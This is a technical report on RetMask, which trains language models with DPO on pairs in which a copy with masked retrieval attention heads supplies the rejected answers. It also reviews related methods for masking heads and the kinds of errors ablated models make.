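# Training language models to prefer their own answers over those of an ablated copy

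## Preference training and ablation: the background

Preference training trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, so that the model becomes more likely to write answers like the chosen one than like the rejected one. In one recent proposal, developers ablate a copy of the model by switching off some of its internal components, then label whatever the copy writes as rejected.

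Ma and Okazaki (2026) give an example in *From Interpretability to Performance*. The prompt asks for an introduction to Chengdu Push Biotechnology, a chemical company at No. 8 Wuke West Second Road in Chengdu. The original model opens with the company's name. The ablated copy, which lacks a group of components that carry text over from the prompt, gives a fluent but wrong answer that includes the claim "Chengdu is a major chemical hub" and puts the factory on "Wuke Road". Training on this pair favours the original model's answer. Neither a person nor an AI judge compared the answers, because the label follows from which model wrote each one.

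Ablation, or masking, removes a component's contribution to a model's computation, for instance by setting the component's output to zero. In this report, the ablated model is the copy damaged in this way, and the intact model is the original.

### Where preference pairs come from

Preference data usually comes from human judgement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which a model that has already learned from good demonstrations writes two answers to each prompt, and human labellers mark the one they prefer. Developers can also have a language model do the labelling, with people supplying only a written rubric. Or they can do without a judge and have a weaker model write the rejected answers.

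Ma and Okazaki built pairs of the last two kinds for comparison. In one set, Google's Gemma-3-27B ranked answers that all came from the same model. In another, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model supplied the rejected answers for training an 8-billion-parameter one. Ablation resembles the weaker-model approach because the label depends on which model wrote the answer. But a smaller model differs from a larger one in nearly everything, including what it knows, how it reasons and how it phrases things, whereas an ablated copy shares every weight with the intact model except those the developers zeroed. The hope is that the two answers will differ mainly because of what the missing components do.

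### The DPO loss

The older way of training on such pairs has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, which assigns a score to any answer, and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets rid of both stages. It starts from the objective that the reinforcement learning would have pursued:

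$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer and $r$ the reward. The policy $\pi$ is the language model, regarded as a probability distribution over answers. The second term is a penalty on how far $\pi$ has moved from a frozen model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, and rearranging that solution expresses the reward through the policy that maximises the objective:

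$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, which is too expensive to estimate in practice. Fortunately it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of pairwise choice, makes the probability that one answer beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from pairs:

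$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with weights $\theta$. The chosen answer is $y_w$ (w for "win"), the rejected answer is $y_l$ (l for "lose"), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the training data. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

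The logarithm $\Delta(y)$ measures how much more or less probable an answer is under the model in training than under the reference policy, and the loss compares its value for the chosen answer with its value for the rejected one. When training starts from the reference policy, both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the two logarithms differ by about 1.39. The loss on this pair falls to 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$ and to 0.405 with $\beta = 0.5$. So the smaller $\beta$ is, the further the model must move from the reference policy to reach a given loss.

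Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It also weights each pair by how badly the model currently misranks it, so pairs already in the right order have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

The preference loss has no term for answer quality. Its inputs are the two answers and a label marking which one is preferred, and the formula is the same whether the label reflects an expert's judgment or only records which answer came from the ablated copy of the model.

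### Two senses of "reference"

In the loss, "reference" means only $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this model as fixed, with only the target policy changing during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the loss limits drift implicitly, through $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, without a separate penalty term. One might also loosely call the model that wrote the rejected answers a reference, since it provides the standard that the intact model is supposed to beat.

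In ordinary DPO the confusion does little harm, because the standard pipeline samples both answers from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, but it matters with ablation. RetMask, the method of Ma and Okazaki, uses the intact model as the reference policy, as the starting point for training, and to generate the chosen answers. The ablated model only generates the rejected answers. Its probabilities don't appear in the loss, so it can be deleted once those answers are generated. If the ablated model were used as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the penalty would keep the trained model close to it, which is the opposite of the goal.

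Rafailov and colleagues try to keep $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ close to the distribution that the answers came from, and they suggest a workaround for data sets whose original model is unavailable. By design, RetMask draws half of its data, the rejected answers, from a distribution other than the reference policy's. Some of these answers will be texts that the intact model would almost never write.

### Attention heads and ablation as a test

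The components that RetMask switches off are attention heads. A transformer, the architecture behind these language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Every layer contains many heads that work in parallel. For the current token, a head computes attention scores over that token and the earlier ones, which amount to a set of weights, and uses them to form a weighted average of information from those positions. Call the result $z_h$ for head $h$. The layer then applies a matrix, the output projection $W_o$, in which each head has its own block of columns:

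$$\text{attention output} = \sum_h W_o^{h}\, z_h$$

This sum goes into the running vector that later layers take as input. Because the heads' outputs are added together, a single head is easy to remove. If $W_o^{h}$ is zero, head $h$ still computes its attention scores but adds nothing to the sum. The other heads in its layer are unaffected, but heads in later layers receive a different input. Ma and Okazaki ablate heads in this way. They obtained their clearest results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 heads.

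Well before anyone thought of training on the results, researchers were using ablation to find out what attention heads do. Attention scores are easy to read off, but Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, explain that they are weak evidence of what a head contributes, because a head can attend to the right target without the model needing that head. They therefore rank heads by attention, mask the top-ranked ones, and measure how much performance drops. In models that process images as well as text, masking the top 20 heads lowered accuracy at locating a described object by up to 80 percentage points, while masking 20 random heads had little effect. Without this random-head control, the drop might only mean that masking any 20 heads hurts the model.

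Null results also need careful interpretation. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that when a model already answers every test question correctly, removing one head has too little effect to change the score. The score changes only when the experimenters remove the whole group of heads.

### The needle test and the retrieval score

The heads that matter for RetMask are the retrieval heads, which copy relevant tokens from the context into the answer. Researchers find them with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, somewhere in a long, unrelated text, the haystack, and then asks a question that only the needle answers. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) reproduces the best-known needle, in which the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park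 on a sunny day. The tester then asks for the best thing to do in San Francisco.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, turned this test of whole models into a measurement of single heads. The version that they published at the ICLR conference, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), sets two conditions for saying that a head has copied a token. The token that the model is writing must belong to the needle, and the position to which the head gives its highest attention score must be that same token inside the needle. The retrieval score of a head is the share of the needle that it copies, averaged over tests:

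$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{\mathcal{T}} \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tests, $k$ the tokens of the needle in a given test and $g_h$ the tokens that head $h$ copied in it. Take a needle of 10 tokens. A head that copies 6 of them in one test and 2 in another scores 0.6 and 0.2, and its retrieval score over the two tests is 0.4.

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests on each model: three sets of needles and haystacks, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and 10 positions for the needle at each length. They checked by hand that the model could not have answered from memory. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1.

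The 0.1 threshold is low, and because the score is an average, heads that behave differently can reach it. A head scores 0.1 if it copies one token in ten in every test, or if it copies the entire needle in one test out of ten and nothing in the rest. Wu and colleagues therefore also report the activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token. Another limitation is that the score depends on literal copying in an artificial task. Zhang, Yin and colleagues, in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead select heads by the attention between the user's question and the context in a handful of realistic examples.

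### What Wu and colleagues found

Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads in every model they examined, across four families (Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral), but the heads were few. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored exactly zero, and about 3% to 6% scored above 0.1. (The abstract says "less than 5%", which is below the top of the range in the text.) Retrieval heads also seem to come from pretraining, the first and largest phase of a model's training. When Wu and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further on long texts or on chat, the scores of individual heads correlated at 0.84 or higher.

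*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports that, in one configuration of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, continued pretraining preserved every existing retrieval head and raised the average number from 4 to 7. Later training can evidently add retrieval heads, at least in models this small.

The most relevant evidence for RetMask comes from masking experiments. In a long-context version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, needle accuracy was 63.6% after masking the 20 highest-scoring heads, compared with 94.7% after masking 20 random heads. Masking 50 retrieval heads reduced accuracy to below 50% in every model compared. The masked models still wrote grammatical sentences. When asked about San Francisco, one recommended going to the beach. Such an answer is more useful as a rejected example than gibberish, because a model needs little training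 to avoid gibberish.

Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance on tasks without a planted sentence. On questions about recent news articles, Mistral-7B-Instruct had an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 47.5 with 50 retrieval heads masked and 32.3 with 100 masked, compared with more than 55 in the control conditions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 45.1% when it wrote out its reasoning. Masking 50 retrieval heads reduced that to 22.1%, and masking 100 reduced it to 2.0%. These problems are only a few sentences long, so retrieval heads evidently matter in short prompts too. The model has to keep referring to the numbers in the question as it writes out its reasoning. Masking changed little when Mistral answered directly from memory.

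Masking random heads did lower accuracy on GSM8K, however, to 34.4% with 50 heads and 21.3% with 100. The abstract's statement that pruning random heads leaves the model unaffected applies to retrieval, not reasoning. Any ablated model will therefore show some general damage along with the damage specific to the heads removed, so a training experiment needs a random-head control, just as a masking experiment does.

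The set of heads that do the copying changes with the context and from one token to the next. Wu and colleagues found that only some heads respond to every context: 12 in the Llama model and 36 in a Yi model. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked heads token by token in Llama-3.1-8B. About 13 heads were copying at any given step, but 238 different heads did so at some point. The set active at a given step overlapped only partly with the 20 heads that score highest on average (a Jaccard similarity of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical sets). When Lin and colleagues masked the heads active at the current step, other heads, including several of the top 20, took over part of the copying, but not enough to keep the answer correct. An ablated model built from a fixed list of heads has therefore lost much of its copying ability, but probably not all of it.

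How much retrieval ability the ablated copy loses also depends on the model. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* finds that a small minority of heads do most of the retrieval in Qwen, while most heads do some in OLMo, a family of open models. In a model like OLMo, switching off the top few percent of heads should do less damage, so the rejected answers should differ less from the chosen ones.

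### Why the idea attracted interest

Wu and colleagues hoped their discovery would help reduce hallucination and the memory that long contexts take up, but they did not propose a way to use it in training. Interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside models, offered little help with this. Ma and Okazaki recall that other researchers had located components that store facts, but that Gu and colleagues (2024) found that editing these components harmed general abilities. They also cite Mondal and colleagues (2025), who intervened on neurons specific to one language and got no improvement on practical tasks.

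Some work puts retrieval heads to use, mostly at inference time. Zhang and colleagues built a retriever from the attention of their selected heads, and *DySCO* (2026) uses the same kind of head to rescale attention as the model generates text. RetMask instead changes the model's weights. It masks retrieval heads, as Wu and colleagues did to show that the heads matter, and uses the resulting bad answers as training data. Ma and Okazaki report that models trained this way do better on long texts. The closest precedent they name is by Huang and colleagues (2025), who also masked retrieval heads, to make long answers more faithful to their sources, but trained with supervised fine-tuning, whereas RetMask uses DPO.

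## How the training pairs are made

Ma and Okazaki's method, RetMask, starts with a collection of prompts that people have typed into chatbots and a model that already follows instructions.

1. Score every attention head on the needle test. Ma and Okazaki use the script by Wu and colleagues at 20 text lengths of up to 5,000 tokens, with the needle at 10 positions in each.
2. Select the heads whose retrieval score reaches a threshold $\tau$. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a threshold of 0.1 selects 40 heads. In Qwen3-8B a threshold of 0.05 selects 79, and the two Olmo-3 models, each with 7 billion parameters, also get 0.05.
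3. Copy the model and, in the copy, set the selected heads' columns of the output projection $W_o$ to zero.
4. Take the prompts from an existing dataset and discard the answers that came with them.
5. Sample one answer to each prompt from the intact model and one from the ablated model. Label the intact model's answer chosen and the ablated model's answer rejected.
6. Train the intact model on these pairs with DPO, using a frozen copy of it as the reference policy.

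*検索ヘッドに基づく大規模言語モデルの長文脈処理の改善*, a Japanese conference paper by the same two researchers (Ma and 岡崎, 2026), counts 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B, slightly more than in the Llama model. The method switches off about 4% of the heads in Llama and 7% in Qwen3. Step 3 only edits stored weights, so standard software for fast text generation can run the ablated copy unchanged.

The Japanese paper also includes an example pair from the training data. A user who had 10 apples, ate 2 and gave 1 to a friend asks how many are left. The intact model subtracts step by step and answers 7. The ablated model leaves out the apple given to the friend and answers 8.

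Discarding the dataset's own answers narrows the comparison, because using them as the chosen answers would make each pair also contrast two different chatbots. Even two samples from the same model differ by chance, so only a large collection of pairs can isolate the effect of the missing heads.

RetMask labels answers by which model produced them, so the chosen answer can be wrong. One example in Ma and Okazaki's paper is a multiple-choice question about two tables in a network router, the RIB and the FIB. The intact model picks option B, but the right option is A (routers fill the FIB from the RIB). RetMask would still label the intact model's answer as chosen.

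### Scale, cost and a missing setting

Most of the prompts come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of conversations between people and language models. The prompts are short, averaging about 64 tokens. The number of pairs varies a little between models because Ma and Okazaki filter out samples with personal information and lose others when generation fails.

| Model | Threshold | Pairs | Average answer (tokens) |
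|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 294,121 | 495 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.05 | 293,460 | 1,643 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.05 | 296,224 | 825 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.05 | 298,308 | 1,817 |

Qwen3 and Olmo-3-Think write out their reasoning before they answer, which explains the longer texts.

Finding the heads takes about 2 GPU hours, and generating the answers takes 12 to 36. Every training run finished within 24 hours on four H100 or eight H200 GPUs, so each used at most 96 or 192 GPU hours. Training may therefore take several times as many GPU hours as making the data.

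In principle, any collection of prompts can be used if the model can handle them. Ma and Okazaki also used 280,184 opening prompts from WildChat, a similar set of conversations, and 91,134 harder problems from Guru-RL-92K, a dataset for reinforcement learning. The intact Llama model often fell into repetition on the Guru problems, so they did not use these problems with Llama. Qwen3 often wrote more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning before reaching an answer, and masking its retrieval heads made the texts even longer and more repetitive, so they ran it with reasoning turned off.

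The learning rate rises to $5 \times 10^{-7}$ over the first tenth of the training steps and then falls gradually to $5 \times 10^{-8}$. Ma and Okazaki also tried two higher peaks, $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, on Llama only, and used the best of the three for the other models. Each update uses 512 pairs, so one pass through the Llama data takes about 575 updates.

Neither of their papers gives a value for the $\beta$ in the DPO loss, which sets the penalty for leaving the reference policy. The $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$ they list are settings of the AdamW optimiser. Their training code builds on the software library TRL, and an older version of its documentation, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, gives a default of 0.1. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, also set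 $\beta$ to 0.1 when they ran DPO on answers from a model with masked retrieval heads. Neither fact establishes which value RetMask used, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the released code.

### How many heads to ablate

Ablating too few heads leaves a model that answers almost as well as the intact one, so the answers in each pair differ little in quality. If too many are ablated, the ablated model's text becomes incoherent, and the model being trained learns little from it.

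Ma and Okazaki used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, to look for the range between these extremes. Masking 30 to 50 heads degrades the Llama model's performance to a useful extent, and masking more than 60 makes it collapse. The 0.1 threshold selects 40 heads, which is in the middle of the useful range.

They chose the threshold by training with both 0.05 and 0.1 and keeping whichever did better on HELMET, the long-context benchmark they also use for their main results. To save money, they scored these pilot runs by word overlap with the correct answers instead of using an AI judge. With texts of 128,000 tokens, Llama scored 44.88 before training, 45.92 with a threshold of 0.05 and 46.38 with 0.1. Qwen3 scored 40.62 before training, 41.82 with 0.05 and 40.78 with 0.1. Choosing a setting on the same benchmark used for the main results tends to inflate the scores. The bias is probably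 small with only two candidates, but nearly all of Qwen3's pilot gain depended on the choice.

Ma and 岡崎 plot the distribution of retrieval scores, which gives a rough count of the heads switched off. A threshold of 0.1 would have switched off about 43 heads in Qwen3, apparently too few. A threshold of 0.05 would have switched off about 85 in Llama, well past the point where its performance on MATH-500 collapses. Training on pairs made with that ablated copy still raised the Llama model's score by about one point, so a copy that can no longer do mathematics can evidently still write usable rejected answers to everyday prompts. However, each of these figures rests on a single training run.

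Huang and colleagues reached a higher number of masked heads with RHIO. They measured faithfulness as the share of sentences in an answer that the supplied documents support. In the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, masking 50 retrieval heads lowered faithfulness from 80% to 48%, and masking 100 lowered it to about 36%. Masking 100 random heads from outside the retrieval group left it at 77%. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on unfaithful answers written with 50, 100 or 150 heads masked. Training on the answers written with 100 heads masked produced the most faithful model. They attribute the worse result at 150 to the answers losing coherence, which makes them poor training material.

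The numbers 40 and 100 come from different models and different tests, so neither is a safe default for a third model. Some models may have no workable number. Gemma-3-12B-IT, which also reads images, stopped writing fluent text when Ma and Okazaki ablated its retrieval heads, and they dropped it from the study.

### RHIO's masking operation

RHIO switches heads off at an earlier point in the computation. Let $A_{hij}$ be the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$ while processing token $i$, and let $R$ be the set of the 100 heads with the highest retrieval scores. Huang and colleagues replace the weights with

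$$A'_{hij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } h \in R \\ A_{hij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With all its weights at zero, a head's output $z_h$ is zero, and so is its contribution $W_o^h z_h$. RetMask gets the same zero by erasing $W_o^h$. For a given set of heads the two operations therefore have exactly the same effect on the rest of the model. The only difference is practical, since RHIO's version has to intervene each time the model runs. (The zeros must replace the final weights. Setting the raw attention scores to zero before the model converts them into weights would make the head attend equally to every token, and its output would be a plain average.)

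RHIO and RetMask differ much more in their data than in their masking. For RHIO, Huang and colleagues use 5,677 questions, each with a set of retrieved documents, while RetMask uses hundreds of thousands of short chat prompts. RHIO's faithful answers come from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a far larger model than the ones being trained, and its unfaithful answers come from the masked 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. Each RHIO pair therefore contrasts a strong model with a weak one as well as working heads with masked heads.

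### Replacing a head's output instead of zeroing it

Zeroing is the oldest way to remove an attention head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that Michel and colleagues introduced it in 2019 and used it to test the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model. Researchers have since developed less disruptive methods, any of which could also produce an ablated model.

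It helps to split a head's output into two parts, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does:

$$z_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

Here $\mu_h$ is the head's average output over a collection of texts, and $\delta_h(x)$ is the part that depends on the current text $x$. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces $z_h(x)$ with $\mu_h$, so it removes only $\delta_h(x)$.

The average matters because later layers have adapted to it during training. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a head that adds 100 to the running vector for every input. Zeroing that head could wreck the model even though the head carries no information about the text. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) likewise says that zeroing can push later layers into states that never occur in normal use.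 In its experiments, a model stripped down by zeroing components had to keep more of them to perform well than one stripped down by replacing components with their averages.

Mean ablation would probably make the rejected answers more fluent. A retrieval head's copying depends on the input, so it belongs to $\delta_h(x)$, and the ablated model would lose it under either method. But mean ablation would disturb the model less in other ways, so developers could perhaps mask more heads before the answers became incoherent. The pairs would then differ less in general quality and more in copying.

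The practical effect of switching from zeroing to mean ablation is uncertain. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores fell by 40.6% with zeroing and by 36.3% with mean ablation, a gap well within the variation between repetitions. General abilities fell by 1% with either method. If retrieval heads behave like these five, the choice of method would hardly change the rejected answers. However, *Thinking Sparks!* found in preliminary tests that mean ablation often failed to separate one group of heads clearly from another. This is a reason to stay with zeroing, because such a failure would be a serious drawback for a method that depends on retrieval heads being special.

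Resampling ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another text. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) does this by processing texts in batches of 25 and shifting the outputs along by one or more texts, so that each text receives another's. A retrieval head treated this way would pass on tokens copied from another prompt. A zeroed model omits the name of the company in Chengdu, but a resampled one might insert a name from an unrelated conversation. Training against such insertions would teach the model to avoid a mistake it rarely makes by itself.

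Resampling is also awkward when the model is generating text, because the borrowed text has to supply an output for every position, and a 500-token answer adds 500 positions. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) handles unequal lengths by replacing outputs only up to the length of the shorter text, which would leave the head working normally after the borrowed text ran out.

Some of the damage from any ablation is indirect, because the changed input can make heads in later layers attend to different tokens. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) prevents this with two runs. The first run, with all heads working, records every attention weight. The second removes the chosen heads but reuses the recorded weights, so later heads still attend to the same tokens. The results were similar to plain zeroing. Using two runs to generate hundreds of thousands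 of answers would roughly double the computation, with little obvious benefit.

Ma and Okazaki and Huang and colleagues report results only for zeroing, so these predictions about the rejected answers remain untested.

### Damaging the input or the answer

Developers can also degrade the model's input instead of the model itself. The model answers a question about some documents, then answers the same question without them, and the second answer becomes the rejected one. With a model that processes images, developers could blur the image or swap it for another. This method doesn't require a needle test or access to the weights, and it works with any model that accepts prompts.

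But removing text from the prompt works only if the prompt contains something removable. A typical LMSYS prompt has 64 tokens and no attached documents, so removing text would mostly change the question. The resulting errors should differ too. A model without the documents has to answer from memory or decline, whereas an ablated model reads everything but carries over only part of it, which produces answers that mix correct details with invented ones. Unlike removing a document, ablation also weakens the model's ability to copy from the answer in progress, such as from an earlier step in a calculation.

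Huang and colleagues provide the closest comparison, between two methods of generating text. Context-aware decoding predicts each next token with and without the documents and exaggerates the difference. Their own method does the same with predictions under two control tokens, one linked in training to faithful answers and the other to answers from the masked model. Their method produced slightly more faithful answers. Both methods are applied after training, so the result is only indirect evidence about which rejected answers make better training data.

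One experiment compared the masked model's answers with two other sources of unfaithful answers for training. For the first, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct swapped names or relations in faithful answers. For the second, a Llama 2 chat model received the question, the documents and a faithful answer, and was told to write an unfaithful one. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on faithful answers alone gave a faithfulness score of 73.0%. Adding the answers with swapped names or relations raised the score to at most 73.5%, adding the Llama 2 chat model's unfaithful answers raised it to 76.4%, and adding the masked model's answers raised it to 80.0%. The order was the same at 13 billion parameters.

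Asking the model for errors changes the input, so this is some evidence in favour of ablation. Huang and colleagues checked the requested answers by hand and found mostly complete fabrications, a narrower range of errors than masking produces. A model that reads the same question without its documents might make a different mix of mistakes, but they did not train on such answers.

### Pairs from another model

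By default, RetMask trains a model on pairs the model generates itself, which Ma and Okazaki call self-synthesis. They also trained Qwen3-8B on pairs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they thought might be more useful because Llama handles long texts better and gains more from RetMask. The scores below are from HELMET, again with word overlap in place of the AI judge.

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
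|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.89 | 47.84 | 47.22 | 42.15 | 40.62 |
| From Llama-3.1 | 51.85 | 49.30 | 47.95 | 43.13 | 40.71 |
| From Qwen3 itself | 52.40 | 48.88 | 48.04 | 43.39 | 41.34 |

Qwen3 scored higher with its own data than with Llama's at every length except 16,000 tokens. Averaged over the five lengths, it gained about 1.1 points from its own data and 0.8 from Llama's. At 128,000 tokens, Llama's data gave almost no improvement. Ma and Okazaki conclude that the training signal is partly specific to the model, because the retrieval heads of different models don't match exactly.

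Llama's answers are also less than a third as long as Qwen3's on average, contain no separate reasoning, and are phrased differently from how Qwen3 would have phrased them. Any of these differences, or chance, could explain a gap of a few tenths of a point.

Huang and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the test. They had Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each write unfaithful answers with their own top 100 heads masked, then trained each model separately on each set. The faithful answers always came from the 70-billion-parameter model, so only the unfaithful ones varied. Both models became more faithful when trained on their own errors than on the other's, even though the two belong to the same family. This gives developers a modest reason to generate new answers for each model if they can, though those who can't may still get some benefit from another model's pairs.

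## The errors that ablated models make

Developers can read an ablated model's answers before training on them, and they would want the errors to be realistic and specific. An error is realistic if the intact model sometimes makes it too, and so has something to unlearn. It is specific if it comes from the missing heads and not from general damage. Some errors have only one of these properties. A model that gets stuck repeating a sentence makes a realistic error, but one that may have little to do with retrieval. A model that drops a company's name from a one-line prompt probably does so because of the missing heads, but the intact model may almost never make that error.

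### Faithfulness to documents

Huang and colleagues made the most systematic check in a pilot study for RHIO. They used CLAPNQ, a set of 300 real web searches, each paired with five documents, one of which contains the answer. Llama 2 chat models answered each question in a paragraph while the researchers masked more and more retrieval heads. A separate model, MiniCheck, then judged whether the documents supported each sentence. The table gives the faithfulness scores in per cent. The last column is the control, in which the researchers masked 100 random non-retrieval heads.

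| Model | No heads masked | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 100 other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 43.1 | 35.6 | 77.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 82.1 | 69.2 | 53.6 | 46.5 | 41.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 86.4 | 75.7 | 70.8 | 67.6 | 51.5 | 88.2 |

In the 7B model, masking the first 25 heads causes almost half of the total fall, as one would expect if the retrieval score ranks heads correctly. Masking the control heads lowered that model's score by only 3 points, and the 70B model scored slightly higher without them. The 13B model's drop was either 7 points or 5, because Huang and colleagues give its unmasked score as 82.1 in one place and 80.1 in another.

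The 70B model loses the least, but masking 100 heads removes only about 2% of its 5,120 heads, compared with about 10% in the 7B model. The smaller loss therefore doesn't show that larger models depend less on retrieval heads.

These scores are good evidence that the damage is specific, but they show little about what kinds of errors the models make. MiniCheck only checks whether the documents support a sentence. An invented fact, a true fact recalled from memory and a garbled sentence can all fail that test, so someone has to read the answers to tell them apart.

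### Types of error

Huang and colleagues read some of the answers and sorted the unfaithful ones into three types. Fabricated answers consist of claims that don't come from the documents. Incomplete answers are partly faithful, with invented material filling the gaps. Inconsistent answers contradict the documents, typically because the model has wrongly combined information from separate documents.

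| Type of error | Intact model | Retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 40% | 36% |
| Incomplete | 48% | 50% |
| Inconsistent | 12% | 14% |

The two columns are close, and Huang and colleagues conclude that masking reproduces the model's real error patterns. However, the sample was 50 unfaithful answers from the 7B model. Every percentage is a multiple of two, which fits 50 answers in each column. If so, the columns differ by two fabricated answers, one incomplete answer and one inconsistent answer. With samples this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in fabricated answers runs from about −15 to +23 percentage points. This rules out a completely different mix of errors but not a moderately different one.

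It also lacks a comparison group, because Huang and colleagues didn't sort the unfaithful answers that the model wrote with random heads masked. If those answers had the same mix, the match would only show what unfaithful answers from this model usually look like, whatever caused them.

Wu and colleagues give a stronger reason to expect realistic errors. They examined what retrieval heads do when an unmasked model fails the needle test. When the model invented an answer, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token of the input, which carries little information. When it recovered only part of the needle, the heads had missed the rest. In both cases the heads failed to copy text they should have copied, and masking causes the same failure deliberately.

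Wu and colleagues also describe a natural error that masking should reproduce less well. Sometimes the retrieval heads are active but attend to the wrong passage, and the model copies something irrelevant. A head whose output is zero can't do this, although the remaining heads still can. The faithfulness scores probably wouldn't reflect the difference, because the document still supports a sentence copied from the wrong part of it.

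The number of masked heads affects both the kind and severity of error. When Wu and colleagues masked only the strongest heads, those with retrieval scores above about 0.4, models began to give partial answers, such as recommending the sandwich but omitting Dolores Park. With more heads masked, the models increasingly invented answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. Developers who want the two answers in a pair to differ in a few details rather than entirely would therefore mask fewer heads.

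Masking just a few retrieval heads can cause an error. *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which studies masking as a way to reduce hallucination, gives an example from NQ-Swap. This dataset replaces the answer in a document with a different name, so a model that ignores the document and answers from memory will be wrong. Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly gave the substituted name, but answered incorrectly when 10 retrieval heads were masked.

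### A company name and a broken format

The RetMask prompts are mostly short chat messages without documents, so the evidence from CLAPNQ may not apply to them. Ma and Okazaki give examples of answers to the same prompt from the intact model, the ablated model, and a control model with an equal number of non-retrieval heads masked.

In the introduction to Chengdu Push Biotechnology, for example, the ablated model drops words from the street name but keeps the number and the district. It also shortens the company's name to "Chengdu", so the sentence reads as if it were about the city. The control model gives the name and address in full. The ablated model seems to stop copying partway, as one would expect from a model that has lost most of its retrieval heads but still has some weaker ones.

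Another prompt asks the model to rate a story from 1 to 100 in a fixed JSON format, with a whole number in a field called "score". The intact model gives a score of 20 in that format and then adds an explanation. The ablated model writes something that resembles JSON but has the wrong field names, with "Poorly Set Up World" under "Quality" and 90 under "Final Score".

The control model also breaks the format, by giving its score of 20 in ordinary prose, although Ma and Okazaki describe this failure as unique to masking retrieval heads. If anything, the ablated model follows more of the instruction, since it attempts JSON. Its answer differs in giving a high score to a story it has just criticised. The model may have lost track of its own text, but the models sample their answers at random, so a single odd number could also be chance.

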